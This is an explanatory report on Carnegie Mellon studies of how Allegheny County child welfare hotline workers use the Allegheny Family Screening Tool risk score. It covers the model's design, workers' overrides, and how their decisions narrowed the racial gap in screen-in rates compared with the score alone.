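# Haiyi Zhu's studies of child welfare workers using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

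## The hotline, the risk score and the two studies

Haiyi Zhu is a researcher in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2022 Zhu and nine colleagues published two papers about workers at the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a county of 1.2 million that includes Pittsburgh. These workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county will investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that gives a report a risk score from 1 to 20, to help them decide. One paper describes how the workers use the score. The other examines whether their decisions left a smaller gap between Black and white children than the score alone would have produced.

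*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research that found about one in three American children has some contact with the child protection system before turning 18. The paper calls the AFST the first automated risk model to help child protection staff make decisions. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool.

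### From the phone call to the decision

Suppose a teacher reports that two young brothers keep coming to school unwashed and that their mother seems to be using drugs. The report, called a referral, reaches the county through either the state's ChildLine hotline or the county's own line. The possible next steps depend on a distinction in Pennsylvania law.

Child protective services (CPS) referrals allege abuse or severe neglect. The county must investigate all of them and must start within 24 hours, as the tool's developers explain in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of the county's documents on the AFST. General protective services (GPS) referrals are mostly about neglect. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) listed poor supervision, unsafe or unsanitary housing,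 truancy and a parent's substance abuse as examples, and pointed out that such problems sometimes come from poverty. The teacher's report would fall under GPS. Hotline staff can screen a GPS referral in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation). The AFST scores both kinds of referral, but only GPS screening decisions can depend on the score.

Most of the hotline's work is discretionary in this sense. The county received 15,768 referrals in 2017, and 11,751 of them were GPS, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). In the six years before the county introduced the tool, staff screened out 52% of GPS referrals.

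A call screener takes the teacher's call, lists the children and adults in the household and looks them up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the county jail, publicly funded mental health care and other services. One click then produces the AFST score. This process typically takes 30 to 60 minutes. The screener recommends a decision, and a supervisor reviews the report, the recommendation and the score before making the final decision. The supervisor can also send the report back if it needs more information. Before anyone decides on a full investigation, staff can do a field screen, which is a check on the child's safety and well-being. When the county introduced the tool, it required a field screen if the allegations affected a child aged 3 or younger, and also for the fourth referral about a family within two years if no one had yet investigated.

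The two 2022 papers differ on when the screener runs the AFST. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, write that the screener made a recommendation first and ran the tool afterwards. According to Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, the screener runs it first and takes the score into account when recommending. The order matters because the score cannot influence a recommendation that has already been made, so the supervisor has an independent human judgement to compare with the score. The order in Kawakami and colleagues' paper is probably right for recent years, since Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the same one. Cheng and colleagues were describing the tool's first version, so practice may have changed, although they write in a caption that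 screeners make recommendations with the score at hand.

If the supervisor screens the referral in, an investigator from a different office visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. In severe cases a court orders a placement, which means the child is removed from home and put in foster care. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services stated in an April 2024 review of research on the tool that neither investigators nor later caseworkers see the score. Families and their lawyers cannot learn the score either, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Pulitzer Center.

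### Why the county wanted a score

Before August 2016, screeners did this work without a risk score. They could already open the records, but the county could not ensure that they read them or weighed them consistently, so a father's recent arrest might count heavily in one referral and go unnoticed in the next. When the developers applied their model to past referrals, they found that staff had screened out one in four of the children with the highest scores and had screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, only 1% of which led to a placement within two years. The comparison is somewhat circular because the model itself assigned the risk levels, though half of the highest-scoring children whom the county did investigate entered foster care. The county hoped the score would help it miss fewer dangerous situations, intrude on fewer families without cause and make screeners more consistent.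 Critics warned that a model built from a biased system's records would reproduce the bias, and that it could make absurd errors that no person would make. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who has written about automation in public services, and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group, also worried that a county short of money might one day let the score decide alone.

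### What the model predicts, and from what

A screener would most like to know whether a child will come to harm if the county does nothing. The developers could not model that directly, because the county investigates about half of the children referred to it and its actions change what happens next. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model. The developers found only 21 children with a referral between April 2010 and February 2015 who later died or suffered critical injury from maltreatment. GPS referrals had no meaningful official finding of maltreatment to use instead.

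They chose two events that county records do capture, and version 1 of the AFST had a separate model for each. The placement model estimated the probability that a child would enter foster care within two years of being screened in. The re-referral model estimated the probability that a child would be reported again within two years of being screened out. The county defended placement as a target by arguing that the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency, since a judge makes the decision and the parents, child and county all have lawyers. This is only partly convincing, because most children reach a judge through caseworkers, so a high placement score also predicts what the agency will do.

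To build the models, the developers used 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, each covering one child in one referral. They started with more than 800 variables: earlier referrals, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, behavioral health diagnoses, poverty in the family's ZIP code. Many of these measured a person's history over the previous 90, 180, 365 or 548 days. The method was probit regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

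P(event) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the variables, the b's are the weights that best fit past cases, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developers discarded variables with little statistical signal, refitted the model on 50 random draws of 30% of the records, and kept the variables that were consistently predictive. That left 112 variables, with 71 in the placement model and 59 in the re-referral model, some in both. The county then expressed each child's probability as a score from 1 to 20.

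The tool does not use race as a variable. The county had been willing to include race if doing so made the predictions substantively better, but it did not. In 2019, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, correlate with race, so race could still influence the score.

The county reported an accuracy of 70% for the placement model at launch, after correcting an earlier, higher figure. This accuracy is the area under the curve, which means that if one child who later entered foster care and one who did not are picked at random, the model ranks the first as riskier about 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

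### What the screener sees

In version 1, every child in a referral had two scores, but the screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the referral. Cheng and colleagues give an example with two children. The first has a re-referral score of 1 and a placement score of 15, and the second has a re-referral score of 10 and a placement score of 3. The screen shows 15 with a "high risk" label. Scores of 1 to 9 counted as low risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 15 to 20 as high.

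After that step, the screener cannot tell which child the number belongs to or which event it predicts. If the first brother's two scores had been swapped, the screen would have looked the same, but the 15 would have meant that someone was likely to call the hotline again, which is much less serious than foster care. The second brother's highest score is a 10, but he shares the label and the outcome because one decision covers every child in the referral.

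Under the county's high-risk protocol, also called mandatory screen-in, referrals with the highest placement scores (18 or more) went to investigation unless a supervisor overrode the default and documented the reasons. From August 2016 to May 2018, 29.3% of children in discretionary referrals had a score that triggered the protocol, and supervisors screened out 21.0% of those children.

### Later versions and the tool's status in 2026

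The county replaced version 1 in late 2018, in December according to its own documents and in November according to Cheng et al. and Rittenhouse et al. Version 2 dropped the re-referral model and predicted only placement. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later explained that a high re-referral score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Version 2 also used birth records instead of public assistance records. Its developers set the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero. They adjusted the model again in January 2019, when the available data changed, and version 3 followed in July 2019.

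The county also changed its protocols. By 2019 it had introduced a low-risk protocol, which made screening out the default for low-scoring referrals about older children. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that it covered scores below 11 where no child was under 12, and that it initially applied to only 4% of referrals. By April 2024 it had expanded considerably, to scores of 1 to 12 where every child was at least 7. At that time, the high-risk protocol applied to scores of 18 to 20 where at least one child was under 16. When either protocol applies, the screener sees the protocol's name instead of a score. Supervisors can still override both defaults.

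The AFST was still in use in 2026. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in an article published that July, name version 3 as the most recent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool in the present tense as a support for professional judgement. According to the page, the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years." This is less precise than the technical accounts, in which the model predicts a court-ordered removal.

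The tool may also come up in court. In April 2026, NCCPR (2026) reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a suit by a disabled couple who allege that the county's child welfare agency took their child because of their disabilities. The suit names only people as defendants, but NCCPR expects the AFST to figure in the case if the parties do not settle.

### Zhu's group and the two papers

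Before studying the hotline staff, Zhu and several of the same colleagues asked what people outside the county's offices would consider a fair model. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 parents and social workers, who thought aloud as they explored a model's predictions in an interactive display. The participants compared pairs of cases and said whether the two deserved the same treatment, at first without seeing the predictions. They also judged three definitions of fairness from the technical literature. "Unawareness" means that the model does not use an attribute such as race. "Statistical parity" means that it labels the same share of each group as high risk. "Equalized odds" means that its rates of false alarms and missed cases are the same across groups.

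The participants slightly preferred equalized odds, but they agreed very little on most of the individual pairs. A slight preference among 12 people is weak evidence about parents or social workers in general. It is still relevant because the 2022 paper on racial disparities mainly uses a measure of statistical parity, the difference between the shares of Black and white children screened in. The paper also reports error rates.

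The two 2022 papers have the same ten authors and appeared at the same main annual conference on human-computer interaction. Anna Kawakami is the lead author of the paper on how workers use the score, and Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton are joint lead authors of the paper on disparities. Zhu is the last author of the disparities paper and the second to last of Kawakami's, just before Kenneth Holstein. In this field, the final places usually go to the senior researchers who supervised the work. The county gave the group access to its office and data, and the authors state that they did the analysis and writing independently.

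Cheng and colleagues analyzed screening decisions from 2015 to 2018, so every score in their comparison comes from version 1 of the tool, which used two models. The interviews for both papers took place in July 2021, more than two years after the re-referral model was removed.

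## How call screeners decide whether to follow the score

By July 2021 the hotline had used the AFST for almost five years, but most research on the tool relied on records of past decisions. Kawakami and colleagues wanted to see how workers used the score day to day, so they visited the office twice over two weeks. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors.

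The researchers sat beside workers and asked them to think aloud. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation that used the AFST. They also spent a total of an hour and a half watching two supervisors make 14 screening decisions with the tool. They interviewed all 13 workers, typically for about 47 minutes. The team then labeled the transcripts and 92 pages of notes with 1,529 codes, short descriptions of what a worker said or did, and grouped similar codes until four themes remained. The themes were workers' knowledge of a case, their beliefs about the tool, pressure from the organization, and the difference between what the model predicts and what workers are trying to decide.

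This method is good for learning how people reason but poor for measuring how common that reasoning is. All 13 workers were volunteers from one office, which had 23 call screener positions in April 2019. Workers with strong opinions about the tool may have been more willing to talk, and others may have been guarded because their employer had arranged the visit. The researchers omitted even the anonymous participant labels from some sensitive quotations.

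### Information that the model lacks

Screeners and supervisors said they decided mainly on the details of the allegation and the circumstances in which someone made it. The model uses only a coarse version of this information. Version 1 did not include the current allegation at all. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services added allegation categories in version 2, partly because their absence might have made the tool less credible to screeners. But a category such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict" leaves out most of what a caller describes.

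One screener recalled a referral that seemed to score high mainly because it included the child's father. The screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and there was no other sign of immediate danger, so workers overrode the score. In another case, the caller raised worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child, so workers screened the referral in despite its low score, which did not account for the visit.

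Workers also talked about "retaliation reports", in which parents repeatedly report each other during a dispute. Each report adds to the family's referral history, which raises the score even if the child is safe. A screener who has spoken to the people involved may recognize this pattern, but may also be wrong, since a parent in a custody dispute can report real abuse. Kawakami and colleagues did not follow up these cases, so their study does not show whether the workers judged them correctly.

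A technical fault provided better evidence that workers can spot a wrong score. Between August 2016 and December 2017, the fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some referrals, largely because database queries returned zeros instead of real values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals.

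Call screeners took the tool into account. Before the tool was introduced, they screened in 58% of the referrals that would have qualified for the high-risk protocol, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But they followed wrong scores less often. They screened in 66% of all referrals that the tool displayed as mandatory screen-ins, and 57% of those that it displayed this way by mistake.

The contrast was larger when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals, compared with 15% of the others. These outcomes are a useful check on the screeners' judgment because investigators do not see the score.

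Workers still missed many errors. They sent most of the wrongly flagged referrals to investigation, and outside the highest scores they showed no clear tendency to discount overestimates. A score counts as wrong here if it differed from the one the model would have produced with correct data, whether or not it was accurate about the child.

Kawakami and colleagues saw workers check scores against other information, and they believe this helps explain the result. That is plausible, but the two studies involve somewhat different information. During the fault, screeners could still open the correct records in the county's database, so they might have noticed a problem just by reading carefully. They could not have learned from any database that a father had lost contact with his child. De-Arteaga and colleagues also pointed out that the workers in their study had learned to make decisions before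 the tool existed, and they asked whether newer workers would do as well. By 2021, four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami's team met had never done the job without the AFST.

### Guessing how the score works

The county deliberately told workers little about the model because its designers and administrators worried that workers who understood it would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Detailed documentation was publicly available online, but workers mostly remembered brief training on how to run the tool and view the score. One screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked, and another compared relying on it to "religious faith".

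Workers experimented with the tool. Screeners made informal bets on what a score would be, and some workers ran a referral without a particular relative, then added the relative and ran it again to see what changed. One supervisor ran the same referral several times and saw the score move from 14 to 7, although nothing in the data seemed to have changed.

Kawakami and colleagues compared the beliefs that workers had formed in this way with the weights in the model's documentation.

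| What workers believed | What the documentation shows |
|---|---|
| More past referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely correct |
| More contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct. Juvenile probation raises it, but some mental health diagnoses lower it slightly, and the model no longer uses public benefit records |
| More people in the referral raise the score | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but wrong for the number of children, which has a negative weight |
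| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong since 2018 |

Workers who thought that larger families scored higher were wrong about the weight the tool gives to the number of children, but they may have noticed a real pattern on the screen. The weight is negative, so an extra child lowers the estimate if nothing else changes. However, the screen shows only the highest score, and each additional child adds another chance of a high score.

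Workers' false beliefs about the tool matter because they use them to decide when to dismiss a score. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy case and saw the score rise. Secrecy about how the tool worked also did not fully prevent gaming. One worker, who correctly believed that allegation types affected the score, was reluctant to enter too many of them if they might raise it unfairly.

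### Pressure to agree

Workers who distrusted the score sometimes followed it anyway. They knew that a county analytics team discussed how often workers overrode the high-risk protocol at monthly meetings. Nobody knew of an official limit, but workers felt that in some months they had crossed an unspoken one. A supervisor described referrals that triggered the protocol even though the allegation was minor and there was no current safety concern. Screeners would ask whether they had to send these for investigation, and the supervisor would talk it through with them "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some workers said they had gone against their own judgment for this reason.

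The county may not have intended this. In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described its monthly quality reports as a way to monitor the tool's performance. If these reports informed the meetings, workers felt that they were being checked when the county was checking the tool.

Disagreeing with the score also took more effort than agreeing. The designers wanted the written reasons for an override to encourage reflection and reveal possible errors, but workers found writing them tedious and doubted that anyone used them. When workers did get replies, some found them dismissive because the replies tended to explain why the score was right, and some workers stopped giving feedback.

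Pressure from caseworkers, who carry out the investigations, favored screening referrals out. One supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 to avoid adding to caseworkers' workload. Caseworkers had also complained to this supervisor about referrals that were investigated only because of the protocol. Those decisions were hard to justify to caseworkers, who could not see the score.

Most workers said that the score played a minor role in their decisions, and some said that it never changed them. But the researchers saw one screener, who claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the score, switch from screening a referral out to screening it in after a high score appeared. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was below the threshold for the protocol and no rule required the change. The researchers observed only seven recommendations,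 far too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, this episode and the jump in investigations of high-scoring referrals after August 2016 are reasons to doubt workers' accounts of their own independence.

### Immediate safety and the two-year forecast

Even with better data, workers would still sometimes disagree with the score, because they are mostly trying to judge whether a child is safe now, while the model predicts placement within two years. Cheng and colleagues, who drew on the same fieldwork, report that one screener said workers ask callers whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds, and whether a parent has a drug problem.

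Screeners have to decide quickly about families with long histories, and in the past they often relied heavily on the allegation. The county wanted the score to make them consider the history too, since a family with a minor complaint today could be heading for a crisis next year. In 2018 a deputy director of the county's human services department said that screeners "want to focus on the immediate allegation, not the child's future risk", and attributed this partly to a lack of trust. Kawakami and colleagues found that distrust was only part of the explanation. Some workers thought long-term risk was the wrong basis for a screening decision. Others were willing to consider it but did not know how to weigh a two-year forecast against the current allegation.

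In Cheng and colleagues' paper, four screeners and one supervisor also doubted that placement was a good sign of maltreatment. Some children enter foster care because of conflict with a parent rather than abuse, for example when a teenager tells the police that they will not go home. Other children are in danger, but foster care is not the right answer for their family. One screener added that the agency's own involvement makes placement more likely.

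Five screeners and two supervisors objected to predicting re-referral, the other outcome that version 1 predicted. They said that a second report may concern something different from the first, and that some people misuse the hotline. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave similar reasons for dropping the re-referral model. It said that high scores could reflect custody disputes, and that screeners had increasingly felt that high-scoring referrals did not need investigation. Dropping the model solved only part of the problem, because past referrals still count towards the placement score.

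The county has evidence that placement scores are related to physical harm. The tool's developers linked past referrals to records from the local children's hospital and found that the odds of a later visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. For comparison, they also looked at cancer, which maltreatment should not cause. They found no clear relationship for children overall, but among non-Black children, high scores were associated with 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit. This suggests that the scores also reflect something besides maltreatment. Even if the link with injuries were strong, a screener could not determine from the score whether a child is safe tonight.

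### Where the score helped and what workers wanted

All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One supervisor gave the physical discipline of a child as an example of a difficult case. A screener thought the score could counter personal bias, for instance when a dirty house might lead a worker to judge the family morally. Another believed the office had become more consistent, but admitted to following the score more when in a hurry.

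Workers generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14, since a middling number with no explanation gave them little to act on. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that those workers also ignored scores in the middle and paid attention to the extremes.

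Above all, workers wanted to know the reasons for a score. They asked which factors had mattered most, whose records had contributed, and by how much. One wondered whether dead relatives could affect the result. Several wanted an explanation they could pass on to the people affected by their decisions. One screener suggested a way to remove an item from the calculation and see the score without it.

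Kawakami and colleagues suggest letting workers add what they know about a case to the calculation, and letting the model learn from patterns in past overrides. They want workers' training to cover situations where the model is likely to fail. They also recommend that agencies give workers balanced feedback, agree with them on how much authority the score should have, and involve both workers and families in choosing what the model predicts. They say these ideas are relevant only where there is good reason to expect a tool's benefits to outweigh its harms. They could not establish from their interviews whether that is true of the AFST.

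### Reactions to ten possible changes

During the same two visits, the group asked 12 of the 13 workers about ten possible changes to the tool, showing sketches of seven. They reported the results in a separate paper, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022). Not every worker saw every idea, and nobody used a working version, so the responses show what workers expected to find helpful but not whether the changes would improve their decisions.

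The most popular idea was to let workers add or remove information and recalculate the score. All eight workers who considered it expected it to help. They would have used it to leave out relatives no longer in the child's life, or a jail term from ten years ago. This is close to the gaming the county feared, and some workers saw the risk. Two screeners suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, and a supervisor suggested requiring a written reason for each change. These safeguards seem sensible, but the original score would lose much of its influence if workers came to treat the adjusted one as the real result.

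Six of eight workers also saw value in a display of the factors the model had and had not considered. Workers were less interested in a curve showing the statistical uncertainty around a score, which some said they would ignore. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual, especially if it pointed to missing data. One screener remembered a child whose serious behavioral health problems did not appear in the records because another county had provided the treatment. The child's score was low, but the referral needed investigation.

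Six of nine workers thought that a display of similar past cases and their outcomes would be at least somewhat useful, partly because it might make decisions more consistent. One supervisor rejected the idea: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." That objection also applies to any statistical model, because its predictions rely on past cases being informative about new ones.

Four of six workers wanted feedback on how their own past decisions had turned out. The other two did not, and feared that managers would use it against them, even though the researchers had asked them to imagine it was confidential. Defining a good decision was also difficult. One screener disliked treating a later placement as proof that screening a child in had been right, since stepping in is partly meant to avoid placement. A supervisor proposed counting only placements and re-referrals within 90 days,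 because later ones may result from events that no screener could have predicted, such as the death of a single mother.

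## How workers' decisions compared with the score alone for Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues found that Allegheny County hotline workers who had the score available screened in Black children at a rate 9 percentage points higher than white children. If decisions had followed the score alone, the gap would have been 20 points. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright that found the opposite in Kentucky, where judges who received a risk score for bail decisions overrode it in ways that left a larger gap between Black and white defendants than following its recommendations would have.

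### The data and the hypothetical rule

The researchers used county records of discretionary referrals from August 2016 to May 2018. The records contain 51,750 entries, each for one child in one referral, so two referrals for a family with two children make four entries. They cover 33,613 children and 24,250 referrals. The researchers left out CPS referrals and families with active cases because the score could not have affected those decisions.

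They counted a child as Black if "Black" was any of the child's race labels in county records, and as white only if "white" was the sole label. A child labeled Black and white was counted as Black, and a child labeled white and Hispanic was in neither group. This gave 26,123 entries for Black children and 21,623 for white children. For simplicity, the paper calls the entries "children".

Because of the fault that displayed wrong scores until December 2017, the researchers used scores that the county had recalculated with correct data. The recalculated scores are the right ones for estimating what the score alone would have done, but some apparent disagreements may be cases in which workers followed a wrong score on their screen.

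The score-only rule screens in every child scoring 15 or more and screens out the rest. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the tool's "high risk" label starts there, and because the rule would then screen in about as many children as workers did (62% of the Black and white children, compared with 58%). The county never told workers that "high risk" meant "screen in", but some understood it that way. One screener wrongly believed that the office had to investigate every referral with the label.

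### The size of the gap

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 26,123 | 21,623 | |
| Score-only rule would screen in | 18,536 (71.0%) | 11,013 (50.9%) | 20.0 points |
| Workers screened in | 16,133 (61.8%) | 11,420 (52.8%) | 8.9 points |

The gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children was about 11 points smaller under the workers' decisions than under the score alone, mostly because the rate for Black children was 9.2 points lower. The rate for white children was 1.9 points higher. Workers screened in 2,403 fewer Black children and 407 more white children than the score alone would have.

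If investigations themselves do harm, it matters which group's rate changes. NCCPR (2019) argued that racial disparities should be reduced by treating Black families more like white families, not by investigating more white families. By that standard, most of the narrowing was in the right direction.

### Where workers and the rule disagreed

Workers departed from the rule in both directions for both groups. The percentages below are shares of all Black children or all white children.

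| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and workers both screen in | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Rule screens in, workers screen out | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Rule screens out, workers screen in | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Rule and workers both screen out | 15.9% | 29.5% |

This report gives 19.5% as the share of white children whom workers screened in but the rule would have screened out, while Cheng and colleagues give 29.5%. Their figure cannot be right, because it would mean that workers screened in about 63% of white children, and the paper's own total is 52.8%. The totals imply 19.5%, and 29.5% matches the share whom both the rule and the workers screened out. The same mistake appears in a later passage about Black children, which gives 15.9% instead of 13.1%. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*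 (2022), for which the group reran its analysis on new county data in late April, neither repeats nor corrects the 29.5% in its text. The error does not affect the main result, which comes from the counts.

Since workers often disagreed with the rule in ways that widened the gap, the authors conclude that workers were probably not trying to reduce it. The counts support this more strongly than the authors suggest. They emphasize that workers screened out 22.3% of all Black children against the rule's recommendation, compared with 17.6% of all white children. But a much larger share of Black children had high scores. Among high-scoring children, workers screened out 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children. Among children who scored below 15, they screened in 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children.

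Both above and below the cut-off, workers were somewhat more likely to screen in a Black child than a white child. This does not prove bias, because Black children above the cut-off tended to have higher scores than white children above it, and 52% of them triggered the high-risk protocol, compared with 44% of the white children. But the pattern suggests that the racial gap in screen-in rates narrowed mainly because workers followed the score loosely. Overall, they screened in about 67% of high-scoring children and 42% of the rest. If they had applied those two rates to Black and white children alike, the gap would have been about 5 points.

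### Other cut-offs and corrected data

Most other cut-offs would have made the workers' effect look smaller, since 15 produces the second-largest gap of all the cut-offs from 10 to 20. The authors acknowledge this and report that the workers' gap was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off they tried. By their counts, a rule that screened in every child scoring 10 or more would have had a gap of 13.8 points, and one that screened in only children who triggered the high-risk protocol would have had a gap of 14.4. Compared with either rule, workers narrowed the gap by about 5 points, rather than the 11 points found with a cut-off of 15. Neither rule is a realistic substitute for the workers, though, since the first would have screened in 85% of the Black and white children and the second 30%.

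The researchers re-ran the analysis because the county objected to the data. On April 19, 2022, county employees told them that the county's own analysis used a different dataset, which identified individual children and active cases more reliably. The county sent the new data eight days later. It also recommended leaving out referrals from truancy courts, and the number of entries fell to 35,697.

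| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only rule, original data | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 points |
| Workers, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 8.9 points |
| Score-only rule, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The narrowing was almost unchanged, at 10.8 points, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that their main finding was robust. However, workers now screened in white children at a rate 6.9 points lower than the rule would have, whereas in the original analysis their rate was slightly higher than the rule's. The rule would also have investigated 59% of children, compared with the workers' 47%. In the original analysis these two rates were about equal, which was one of the two reasons for choosing 15.

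Cheng and colleagues quote a county document that is hard to reconcile with both analyses. It reports that 47% of Black children and 39% of white children had scores of 15 to 20 up to the end of 2017, a gap of only 8 points. They do not explain why this is so much smaller than their own gap of 20 points. The county may have counted different referrals. Its figures also cover almost exactly the period of the technical fault, so they may describe the scores that workers saw and not the recalculated ones. If so, the scores workers saw were less unequal than the correct ones, and part of the 11 points would be due to the fault and not to workers' judgment.

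### Three explanations for the narrower gap

During the 2021 fieldwork, the researchers showed workers charts of the two gaps and asked what they thought. The workers were not surprised, according to a later blog post about the study by Cheng and colleagues. Most already believed the score was racially biased because it used variables that correlate with race. A few said they consciously tried to reduce disparities, but most thought the narrowing was a side effect of how they worked. The workers gave these answers just after learning of a result that reflected well on them, and the researchers present their own three explanations as hypotheses.

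One possible explanation for the narrower racial gap is that workers judged the whole case and treated the score as one piece of information. The researchers watched a screener handle a report about a single mother of four whom a friend accused of using drugs and neglecting her children. Some of the children had serious dental problems, and someone had reported the family for truancy a month earlier. The screener considered the score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because of the combination of drugs, young children, truancy and dental problems. Any one or two of these would not have been enough. A supervisor who thought this way of working reduced disparities said the reduction was "not the intention, just the outcome". This explanation fits the numbers best, since using the score loosely is enough to narrow the gap even if workers never think about race.

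Workers may also have corrected for the score's reliance on records of poverty and contact with public agencies. Six screeners and three supervisors said that the tool scored families with many such records too high and families with few too low. In one case, a judge had told the county to look into a family after a child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score before running the tool, and it gave a 20. The screener still wanted to screen the referral out, because the child was already in custody and an investigation at home would have served no purpose.

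A correction of this kind would tend to lower the screen-in rate for Black children. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and its co-authors, used county data from 2010 to 2014. It reports that 65% of referrals about households with a Black member included someone who had been in the county jail, compared with 40% of other referrals. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%.

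But there is little sign that workers made the correction consistently. If they had, they should have screened out a larger share of high-scoring Black children than of high-scoring white children, but they screened out a slightly smaller share. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among referrals that qualified for mandatory screen-in, workers' screen-in rates did not appear to vary with poverty in the family's neighborhood. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because neighborhood poverty is only a rough substitute for a family's own records.

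Workers gave conflicting accounts of whether they considered race itself. Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on it, and one supervisor said, "I have no idea what races people are." Five screeners said they did consider a family's race, to allow for bias in who gets reported. In one case the researchers observed, a 15-year-old white boy needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist in five years. The screener believed the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white. Another screener imagined a caller reporting a Black family for swearing at a child, and pointed out that the child is not hurt. The researchers say these workers were considering bias, not race itself. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, and the researchers acknowledge that anti-discrimination law gives workers a reason to say they ignore race.

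The last explanation is that workers decided together, which may have reduced the effect of individual biases. Supervisors reviewed each recommendation, and workers in the crowded office also consulted each other informally. The researchers saw one screener ask a colleague to check the list of family members in a referral because the screener had taken an earlier call about the same family. They saw another walk over to a supervisor's desk to discuss a referral the supervisor was deciding.

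The authors only "suspect" that this helped, and they give reasons for doubt. A few supervisors make the final decisions, and one screener complained of having "very limited power". Consultation would also not correct a bias that the whole office shares. The 9-point gap is an average over workers who decided quite differently. Lingwei Cheng (not the Cheng of the disparities paper) and Chouldechova (2022) studied the same hotline in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* and found that senior workers screened in calls far more often than others, even when the scores were the same.

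### Objections to the comparison

The explanations come from interviews in July 2021, about three years after the last decision in the data. By then, the county was using a newer model. Cheng and colleagues reply that the workflow had stayed largely the same, so the interviews probably still reflect some of what happened earlier. That is reasonable for general habits such as consulting colleagues, but less so for beliefs about particular variables. One screener said that families on welfare score higher, although the model had stopped using public assistance records by then. Even for version 1, the county had stated that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The cases the researchers observed also cannot have contributed to a gap that formed years earlier. They show why workers disagree with scores, but not whether workers disagreed differently for Black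 and white children between 2016 and 2018.

A more basic problem is that a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If one group of children is in greater danger, more of them need investigations, and equal rates would leave some without help. Even tossing a coin for each referral would have closed the gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the rates to be equal could harm children, and they leave it to later research to determine how much of the gap reflects need. They argue that workers did not simply equalize the rates, since the interviews and observations suggest that workers were trying to judge each child's safety. That makes it more plausible that the narrowing was justified, but it does not show that the workers' judgments were correct.

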